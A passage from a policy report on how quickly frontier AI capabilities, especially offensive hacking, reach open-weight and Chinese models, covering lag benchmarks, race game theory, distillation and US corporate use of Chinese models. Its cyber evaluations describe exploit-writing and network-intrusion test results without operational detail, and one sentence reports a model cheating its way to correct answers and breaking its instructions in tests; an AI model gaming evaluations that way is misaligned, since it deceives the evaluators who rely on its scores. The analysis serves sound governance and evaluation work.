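They write a model's performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money a developer spends on computation for training. The function *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Both functions rise over time, which has two simultaneous effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys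 more performance, so the biggest spenders reach higher levels than before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described both effects for training data.

The cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given amount of AI computation halves about every two years and that better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months. The second estimate comes from image recognition. If both rates held for a language model that cost $100 million to train, an equivalent would cost about $28 million after one year, which many large companies could afford, and $2.2 million after three, which small companies could afford.

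Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three kinds of developer. A large investor reaches a new capability first, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual. By then the large investor is well ahead again. If the capability is dangerous, governments initially have only a few developers to supervise, but that number keeps growing.

The basic model makes three simplifications, which the paper later relaxes. It holds each developer's spending constant, although leading companies have increased theirs much faster than others, which widens their lead. It assumes everyone has the same access to better algorithms, although leading companies increasingly keep theirs secret, which also helps them. It also assumes developers can use only what they train themselves. This third assumption is the weakest for the purposes of this report because it leaves out open release and theft.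 A regulator can therefore use the falling cost of training to estimate roughly how long a capability can stay exclusive if nobody releases or steals it, but the actual period may be much shorter.

A leader can also lose its advantage when performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending then improved accuracy very little. If a model good enough to help with some crime is already near such a ceiling, followers catch up with the leaders, and the leaders' better models offer little extra protection.

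In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes rules about the frontier from rules about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Frontier rules apply to whatever models are most advanced at the time, and these will keep needing huge computing clusters that a government can find. Rules about a fixed capability have to cover more people every year. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

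Uranium enrichment has stayed difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even with this physical bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) observes that as computation gets cheaper, even an unchanged compute threshold catches more and more small developers, which makes oversight expensive. Lowering the threshold to keep pace with better algorithms would bring in still more developers.

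### What a delay is worth

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. A rule that only delays access can still be valuable if defenders use the time.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in January a leading closed model becomes able to find exploitable flaws in the software that runs water plants. With no rule and no new defences, criminals would use it to carry out ten successful attacks a month. A domestic rule requires safeguards that stop 80% of these attacks. Five months later, an equally capable open-weight model appears abroad and 95% of malicious use moves to it, so successful attacks rise from 2 a month to 9.6. The five-month lag is an assumption, and real lags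 have to be measured with capability tests. Suppose also that plant operators can repair their software in five months, which blocks 90% of attacks from then on. The table gives the number of successful attacks in the first year.

| | No repairs | Repairs finished after five months |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 120 | 57 |
| Rule | 77 | 17 |

After the foreign model appears, the rule prevents less than one attack a month. Nearly all its benefit comes in the first five months, and if nobody repairs the plants, they are then almost as exposed as they would have been without the rule. Without the rule, repairs come too late to prevent the first 50 attacks. With both the rule and repairs, the operators finish the repairs just as the rule's protection runs out.

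The timing is tight, and it depends on somebody noticing the capability at once. If the developer discovers it only in March, the operators finish two months after the foreign model appears and the total doubles from 17 to 34. This is why Pilz and colleagues want governments to make large developers test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. A duty to test and report can stay useful after a duty to block has lost most of its effect, because defenders can use the warning wherever the attack comes from.

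According to Toner, a government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by encouraging developers to hold back open releases temporarily, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also urge more work on defence, because controlling who develops and spreads AI gets harder as the number of developers grows.

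The argument is weakest where no good defence exists. Pilz and colleagues give an example from biology, where a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A delay then postpones the harm but does little to reduce it. The buffer can also end suddenly. Toner worries that a new technique might make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using five to twenty times more training computation would. If algorithms improve at the rate seen in image recognition, that equals roughly two to three years of progress. If such an improvement works on old open weights, their owners could gain those years of progress very quickly. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if progress is very fast and several new threats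 arrive at once.

### Competition between governments

Foreign supply also depends on how foreign governments and companies respond to a rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game in *AI regulation*, using words rather than equations. After a government regulates a technology at home, companies comply, withdraw from the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still serving the same customers. If they move it, the government can tolerate the move or extend its law to conduct abroad.

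Companies can easily move digital products between jurisdictions. When Google scanned library books for its search service, it did so in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and showed the results to Europeans as well. But Lancieri and colleagues think that companies seldom go this far, partly because they expect governments to respond. They cite the American CLOUD Act of 2018. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress required American companies to produce such data wherever they kept it.

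When the game includes other governments, companies can offer jobs and exports to a country that keeps its rules light, as technology firms did in Ireland. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results: countries keep different rules side by side, they agree on common ones, the Brussels effect spreads one country's strict rules, or the market splits. The result depends on how far governments disagree and how much companies lose by making separate versions. After an EU rule, Apple put USB-C sockets on iPhones worldwide because no other government cared much about the old socket. Many governments care about AI, so Lancieri and colleagues expect a divided market with occasional cooperation, and doubt that Europe's AI rules will spread this way.

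The game's weak point is its assumption that every company wants to sell to the regulated country. The last step of the game changes little for a company that only publishes weights, like the hypothetical one in the legal analysis.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models the race itself as a game between two developers, who each choose to work safely or unsafely. If both are safe, each earns 59 points. An unsafe developer facing a safe one can expect 121.6 points unless a disaster wipes out its gains. The only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe if the probability of disaster is below about 52%, and for both to be safe if it is above 92%. In between, each does best by copying the other.

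A unilateral rule could do the most good in that middle range. Suppose the probability of disaster is 60%, both developers are unsafe, and one government then forces its own developer to be safe. The foreign developer would expect about 49 points if it stays unsafe and 59 if it becomes safe, so it has a reason to follow. At a probability of 30%, it would expect 85 points from staying unsafe, and the rule would only give it the lead.

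This result assumes that a disaster ruins the developer that caused it. With deliberate misuse, most of the harm falls on other people, so a developer may see little risk to itself and still gain by cutting corners. The result also depends on the size of the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most models of AI races assume that the winner takes everything, although several AI products may well succeed side by side. If beating a safe rival were worth 70 points instead of 121.6, a foreign developer would also act safely whenever the risk of disaster was above 16%.

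Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply game theory to states considering a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, while pausing is safe but slower. They find that each state has a threshold of harm from catastrophe above which it should pause even if its rival races. Between the range where both race and the range where both pause, there is one where each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In another range, which they call "Subversion", the leading state pauses out of caution and the one behind races to overtake it.

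A simplified calculation with invented odds shows why a lead makes a pause easier to justify. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0. The leading state has a 90% chance of winning if both states race, and a 60% chance if it pauses while its rival races. Pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 6%, because the danger then arises only if the rival wins. Pausing is better for the leader if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.8 times as bad as a victory is good. If the two states are level, and pausing cuts a state's chance of victory from 50% to 20%, the risk falls only from 15% to 12%, and a catastrophe would have to be more than 7.5 times as bad as a victory is good.

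Real governments have more than two options and more than one rival, and a unilateral pause achieves less with each additional rival that races. The 15% figure is also uncertain, since Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers. Their assumption that safety always slows a country down may matter even more for ordinary regulation, which is usually much milder than a pause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions whether countries gain much security by giving up regulation to win an AI race. If a safety rule made the leader's own models safe and lowered its chance of winning only from 90% to 80%, the rule would be worth adopting in this calculation however small the harm from a catastrophe. It would also cut the risk to 3%, all of it from the rival's models, which the rule does not cover.

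## Capability tests: how soon equivalents appear abroad, and by what route

The water-plant example assumed that a foreign open-weight model would match a new hacking ability after five months. Evaluators have measured this lag for many real models, and their estimates for 2026 mostly fall between two and eight months. The estimates vary largely because evaluators used different tests and counted the lag in different ways.

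### Measuring a lag

To measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones, an evaluator scores it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), finds the first closed model that scored as well, and counts the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026.

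By 3 December Kimi still led the open models, and its lag had grown to 93 days because a lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It drops when that happens, so an average over several months will usually be longer than the lag on a release day.

These figures measure how long ago closed models first had the abilities that open models have just matched. A regulator facing a new capability wants to know how long it will stay exclusive. Past lags are a reasonable guide to that if progress is steady, but a poor one if it comes in jumps.

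People also confuse the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones with the lag of Chinese models behind American ones. The two lags are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the American frontier is closed, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out. But a closed Chinese model counts only in the Chinese–American comparison, and an open American model, such as Amazon's Ergo, counts only in the open–closed one. An American regulator can use the Chinese–American lag to estimate when a capability will be available from developers it cannot reach. The open–closed lag matters to every regulator because it shows when people can run the capability without a provider controlling it.

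### Open models against closed ones

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. In October 2025, a similar calculation of its own had found an average gap of three months since 2023.

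The estimated lag depends heavily on the meaning of "significantly". Epoch recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This test is generous because a model that is probably a little worse still counts as equal. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

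Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026. The leading closed models had passed that level five months earlier, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. But each score's margin of error is several points wide, so the two models may have been equally capable.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Open models took about 4.4 months to match closed models on this measure, so at any given date closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o appeared. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the lag at 6 to 18 months throughout the history of open models. The gap has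 not closed, but it has not widened much either, even though open developers have far smaller budgets.

### Hacking ability

General capability indexes combine mathematics, science and coding, most of which no regulator wants to restrict. Among dangerous abilities, hacking has the best measurements of how long other models take to match the frontier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the two strongest open-weight models of spring and early summer 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the latter made by the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a compiled program does. AISI graded 18 of them as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience,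 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

The second kind is a simulated network the model has to break into from start to finish. The best-known one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

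It treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It is also unclear whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in one might fail against a well-run company.

AISI warned that the shorter lag might not last, because in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The next two Chinese releases were an early test of whether open models could make similar gains.

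The first was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Raschka puts it 95 days behind in general ability, but it is much further behind in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model has to write code that uses each flaw in an attack, and more powerful attacks score higher. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any.

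In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Yet it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. At that rate, a criminal who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, if each attempt is independent.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came closer to the frontier. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's. It also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known security flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). These were the developer's own figures, but others also found large gains. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable of developing attack code as the previous model,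 according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that it could build complete exploits on its own. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

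Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting an unguarded rival as dangerous, but its finding is consistent with the ExploitBench scores. US government evaluators had measured Mythos Preview at 57%, close to the figure Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, though the two tests were not set up identically. In other tests, GLM-5.3 was further behind the leading models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that it ranked first among open models on Epoch's hacking index in October, at a level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leaders.

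Open models therefore repeated at least part of the jump within about half a year, although AISI had doubted they would do so soon. Anthropic had given only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, the kind of preparation an adaptation buffer allows.

### Chinese models against American ones

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compares Chinese models with American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI concluded that the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier.

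Its method comes from school examinations. A pupil who solves hard questions must be able, and a question that only able pupils solve must be hard, so one set of answers can yield estimates of both. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and assumes that the probability of success is

*p* = *σ*(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)

where *σ* is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and converts the abilities into a points scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 received 999 and GPT-5.5 received 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the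 time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

Two months later GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released four months before. AISI had also found a four-month gap on its narrow tasks. CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so the model's place on the trend line is much less certain.

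Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The longest lag was the first, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. When the data end in late 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, but several had by May 2026.

This average is longer than Epoch's open–closed average partly because Epoch used a stricter rule, counting models as equal only if they scored within one point of each other. There was also a real difference in the early years, when Meta's Llama models were among the best open ones. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, only 71 days behind the closed leaders.

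Chinese developers have since taken the lead in open models. In December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If an American law had banned publishing weights, users would have lost Ergo but could still have used Kimi, which was better.

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how far the lag depends on the test.

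| Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| AISI: narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI: simulated network | none; below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| CAISI: five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The sharpest disagreement is between DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's of eight, and there are reasonable objections to CAISI's figure. CAISI is a US agency comparing American and Chinese models. DeepSeek's model did badly on PortBench, a software test that outsiders cannot rerun because CAISI has not published it. CAISI also ran the model on only some of the tasks in its hacking benchmark and estimated the full score from those. Finally, CAISI chose to weight the five fields equally. DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics benchmarks, at least as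 well as Opus 4.6, so an index that gave mathematics more weight would have shown a shorter lag.

Lambert (2026), who writes the Interconnects newsletter, raises a more general objection in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. He argues that no single number shows which abilities the models have, and that benchmarks have become a less reliable guide to practical usefulness as training methods change. His main example is an index by Artificial Analysis, but the point applies equally to CAISI's.

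In its defence, CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked those on which DeepSeek did poorly. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, but two of the test sets, CAISI's own PortBench and a set of visual reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, were not in general circulation. CAISI also controlled how much text each model could process and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

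The defence is fairly strong. DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.6 scored 90% and 91% on a public science benchmark, but 44% and 60% on PortBench and 46% and 63% on the visual reasoning puzzles. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Epoch, which isn't a government body, also reports that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that its own four-month estimate may therefore be too short. The two-month figure therefore looks too low as a measure of general ability. However, the eight-month figure should not be applied to hacking, where AISI's more detailed tests mostly gave shorter lags.

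Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into getting the best out of a model. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends. AISI did not try to optimise the open models, as a patient attacker could, and says it has probably underestimated them slightly.

A related problem is that evaluators usually give every model the same amount of text to work with, while attackers are limited by money. AISI estimates that one full run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. The extra attempts help only if the model can at least occasionally complete the attack.

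Raschka and Epoch measure lags from the day a closed model became public, although its developer may have had it for months. Counting from the day the model first existed would make the lags longer. The right starting date depends on the purpose. For defenders it is the announcement, because they can't start preparing until somebody tells them about the capability.

The published lags show how long the most capable model stays exclusive, but not how long its safeguards keep criminals behind. CAISI measured the hacking ability of American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to find out the most they could do, whereas ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. If a closed model refuses to help a criminal, the open model GLM-5.3 may already be the best one available to him.

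Finally, a model can lag more on some tasks than on others. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but was behind both at turning flaws into exploits. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that it did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests. Scores can also mislead. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) covers separate tests by Irregular in which the model broke its instructions. A regulator worried about a particular harm should therefore use the test closest to that harm and treat an overall lag as a rough default. Good tests of this kind are scarce outside hacking. CAISI's biological tests of GLM-5.2, for example, measured how often it answered sensitive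 questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

### Stolen weights and cheaper training

A short lag could result from theft, distillation, cheaper training or independent research. The main route matters because better security at an American laboratory would stop a thief but would not slow a foreign laboratory that does its own work.

Theft of weights is the route with the least evidence, with no confirmed public case up to December 2025. Weights have leaked, however. Besides the LLaMA leak, an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of its older models in January 2024. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China, but these concerned Google's chips and computing systems, not model weights.

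The test results are also hard to explain by theft. A stolen copy would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the original, but the Chinese models match older American ones in some fields and fall well short of them in others. The measured lags can be explained without theft, though they don't rule it out, because a thief could disguise a copy by training it further and a successful theft might never become public.

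Training a model to a given level of capability takes less computation than it used to, which clearly explains some of the catch-up. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as many, and V3 scored higher on Epoch's index. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, the rate Pilz and colleagues took from image recognition, they would cut it to about a fifth over those 21 months. General progress in algorithms could therefore account for most of the reduction, but not for V3's higher score.

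The falling compute requirement explains much less of the recent lags of a few months. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on the index. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch estimates that Kimi's training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations and GPT-5's took 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as many. If the requirement halves every nine months, less than six months of progress would reduce it by a factor of only about 1.5. That leaves a factor of about seven to explain. Some of it may be error, since Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and some may come from Kimi's relative strength on public benchmarks. The rest would have to come from better methods at Moonshot, the work of other laboratories, or distillation.

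By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on the index, though its training used just over half of the 10^25 operations at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

### Distillation

American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese ones of distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs, and in April a US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had breached its terms by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and about 150,000 by DeepSeek.

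DeepSeek has denied training its R1 reasoning model on outputs copied from OpenAI's models. In September 2025 it acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained text written by other companies' models, as does the training data of almost any recent model. The denial and the accusations can both be partly right, because they concern different models and different uses of the outputs.

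Anthropic's figures count the exchanges the developers collected but don't measure how much their models gained. An experiment by DeepSeek gives some idea of what distillation can do. In January 2025 it trained two copies of a mid-sized open model from Alibaba. One used reinforcement learning, practising problems and learning from whether its answers were right. It solved 47% of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest. The other learned from about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1 model, and solved 73%.

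Distillation was the better method for a mid-sized model with a much stronger teacher. Judging by that result, Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough material from Claude to make a noticeable difference, if it was of similar quality. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look too few to have had much effect, though a small number of well-chosen examples can teach a model a specific skill. The result does not apply directly to the largest models, which start much closer to their teachers and have less to learn from them. A model that only imitates its teacher also seldom surpasses it.

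To measure how much distillation has contributed to China's progress, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without the copied outputs and compare the two. No developer is known to have published that comparison for a leading Chinese model, and those able to run it have little reason to. Claims that distillation explains most of China's progress, or almost none of it, therefore go beyond the evidence.

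### Independent training

GLM-5.3 is the clearest evidence of independent work. 钛媒体's *实测GLM-5.3* reports Z.ai's claim that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the further training a developer does after the main run. If so, Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in about two months without training a new base model. According to Axios, Z.ai did this by having the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. There, a model can learn from whether its exploit works, so it doesn't need anyone else's answers.

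The timing gives Z.ai's account some support. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, yet Z.ai still came close to it in exploit tests within five months. However, Z.ai could have learned from other closed models that were on general sale. Post-training can also include distillation, because developers often begin it with worked examples written by a stronger model. No outside auditor has confirmed what went into GLM-5.3. Post-training probably explains most of its gain over GLM-5.2 in hacking, but it is less clear how much of that training was independent.

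Lambert thinks the attention to distillation has led people to overlook these practice environments. He says leading American laboratories pay specialist firms very large sums to build new ones, and laboratories close behind them, often in China, later buy them at a steep discount. He compares this with chip factories, where the first customers pay most of the cost of a new process. If he is right, part of the catch-up comes from ordinary purchases, which neither better protection of weights nor stricter monitoring of customer accounts would affect. He gives no sales figures, so the size of this trade is as uncertain as that of distillation.

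If his account is right, Chinese laboratories should keep up wherever somebody can build an environment that resembles the benchmark, as with coding and hacking. They should struggle in fields such as law, accounting and health care, where the data are private and the tasks are harder to check automatically. Regulators would have more time in those fields than the published lags suggest, but few benchmarks yet cover them well enough to show this.

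## Observed use and misuse of foreign models inside regulated countries

Benchmarks can show that a foreign model is good enough to replace a domestic one, but they don't measure how many people use it or what they do with it. Evidence on both greatly improved in 2026. In the United States, congressional investigators asked companies which Chinese models they were running. In South Korea, someone used several foreign models to attack banks and left the records where a security firm could find them.

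### Chinese models in American companies

In April 2026 the US House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security wrote to the home-rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, to ask about Chinese open-weight models. In July they also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. The Select Committee's resulting *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) came out on 20 November under the names of the two committees' chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino respectively.

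The three companies briefed the investigators and gave them documents, written answers and internal evaluation records. In the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen say they received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed-door meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics.

Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company approved and deployed 25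 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot.

This is good evidence about the three companies, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models to sceptical investigators, but much weaker evidence about American business in general. The committees chose the companies rather than sampling, and they described the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Both chairmen are Republicans, and they wrote the report to support restrictions on Chinese models and help for American ones. Outsiders also cannot check the report's classified annex. The report's claims about Beijing's intentions therefore need more independent support than the companies' statements about their own software.

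The companies were not evading any rule. CNBC, as quoted on Slashdot, reported that American companies may use Chinese models, although some government departments ban them. The chairmen conceded in July that companies had practical reasons for using them. Their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), lists good performance, lower cost, easier customisation and less dependence on a few suppliers. The cases therefore do not show how much use regulation has pushed to foreign models, but they do show that these models were good enough for large companies to adopt without that push. A rule that made American models more expensive or less useful would presumably lead more companies to switch.

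DoorDash's answers also suggest that a rule for deployers could work quickly. The company said replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. An American regulator could tell DoorDash to stop using Qwen, even though it has no power over Alibaba's decision to publish the model.

### What the usage figures leave out

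The chairmen's first finding is that American use of Chinese open models is wide but hard to track. Their main figure is Chinese models' 41% share of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. *Beyond DeepSeek*, published by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI) in December 2025, had already concluded that Chinese open-weight models had caught up with or overtaken others in adoption.

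Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, and some programmers may never open the files they download. Airbnb could download a model once and use it for millions of conversations. The figure also leaves out closed models, so it doesn't measure Chinese models' share of all AI use.

Data from services that pass requests on to many models come closer to measuring use. One such service, OpenRouter, offers more than 400 open and closed models. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Chinese open models rose from almost none of OpenRouter's queries in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2026. Its customers mostly want to switch between models, so they are probably more willing than average to try a cheap new one. The figure may overstate the Chinese share because it leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.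 It also leaves out anyone who runs a model on their own servers, as Airbnb does, which may understate the share, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that Chinese models dominate the usage rankings on OpenRouter and Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files. They could do so with only a 30% share of queries, because rankings list models individually. Several Chinese models could fill the top places while the many models below them together handle most of the queries.

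Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that a US startup pitching a product built on open-weight models has roughly an 80% chance of using Chinese ones. The estimate covers only startups that build on open-weight models. If a quarter of AI startups did so, for example, about a fifth of all AI startups would be using Chinese models. The estimate also leaves out established companies, and it is one investor's impression rather than a count.

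A company survey could include models on private servers, which these measures all miss. But it would leave out individuals and criminals, and companies can report only the models they know about. Before it became public that Composer 2 was based on a Chinese model, a firm whose programmers used it every day could have said in good faith that it used no Chinese model.

### How a model drops out of sight

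Composer 2 shows how a model's foreign origin can become hard to see. Moonshot published the weights, and Anysphere trained them further, renamed the result and put it into Cursor, where programmers used it as an Anysphere product. According to the chairmen, the Chinese origin became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

When a company downloads a foreign model's weights, the regulator loses the first signs that the model is in use. The hosting site may record which internet address downloaded the file, but not what happened next. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so there were no invoices to inspect. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Running them there also leaves no cross-border traffic for a regulator to notice.

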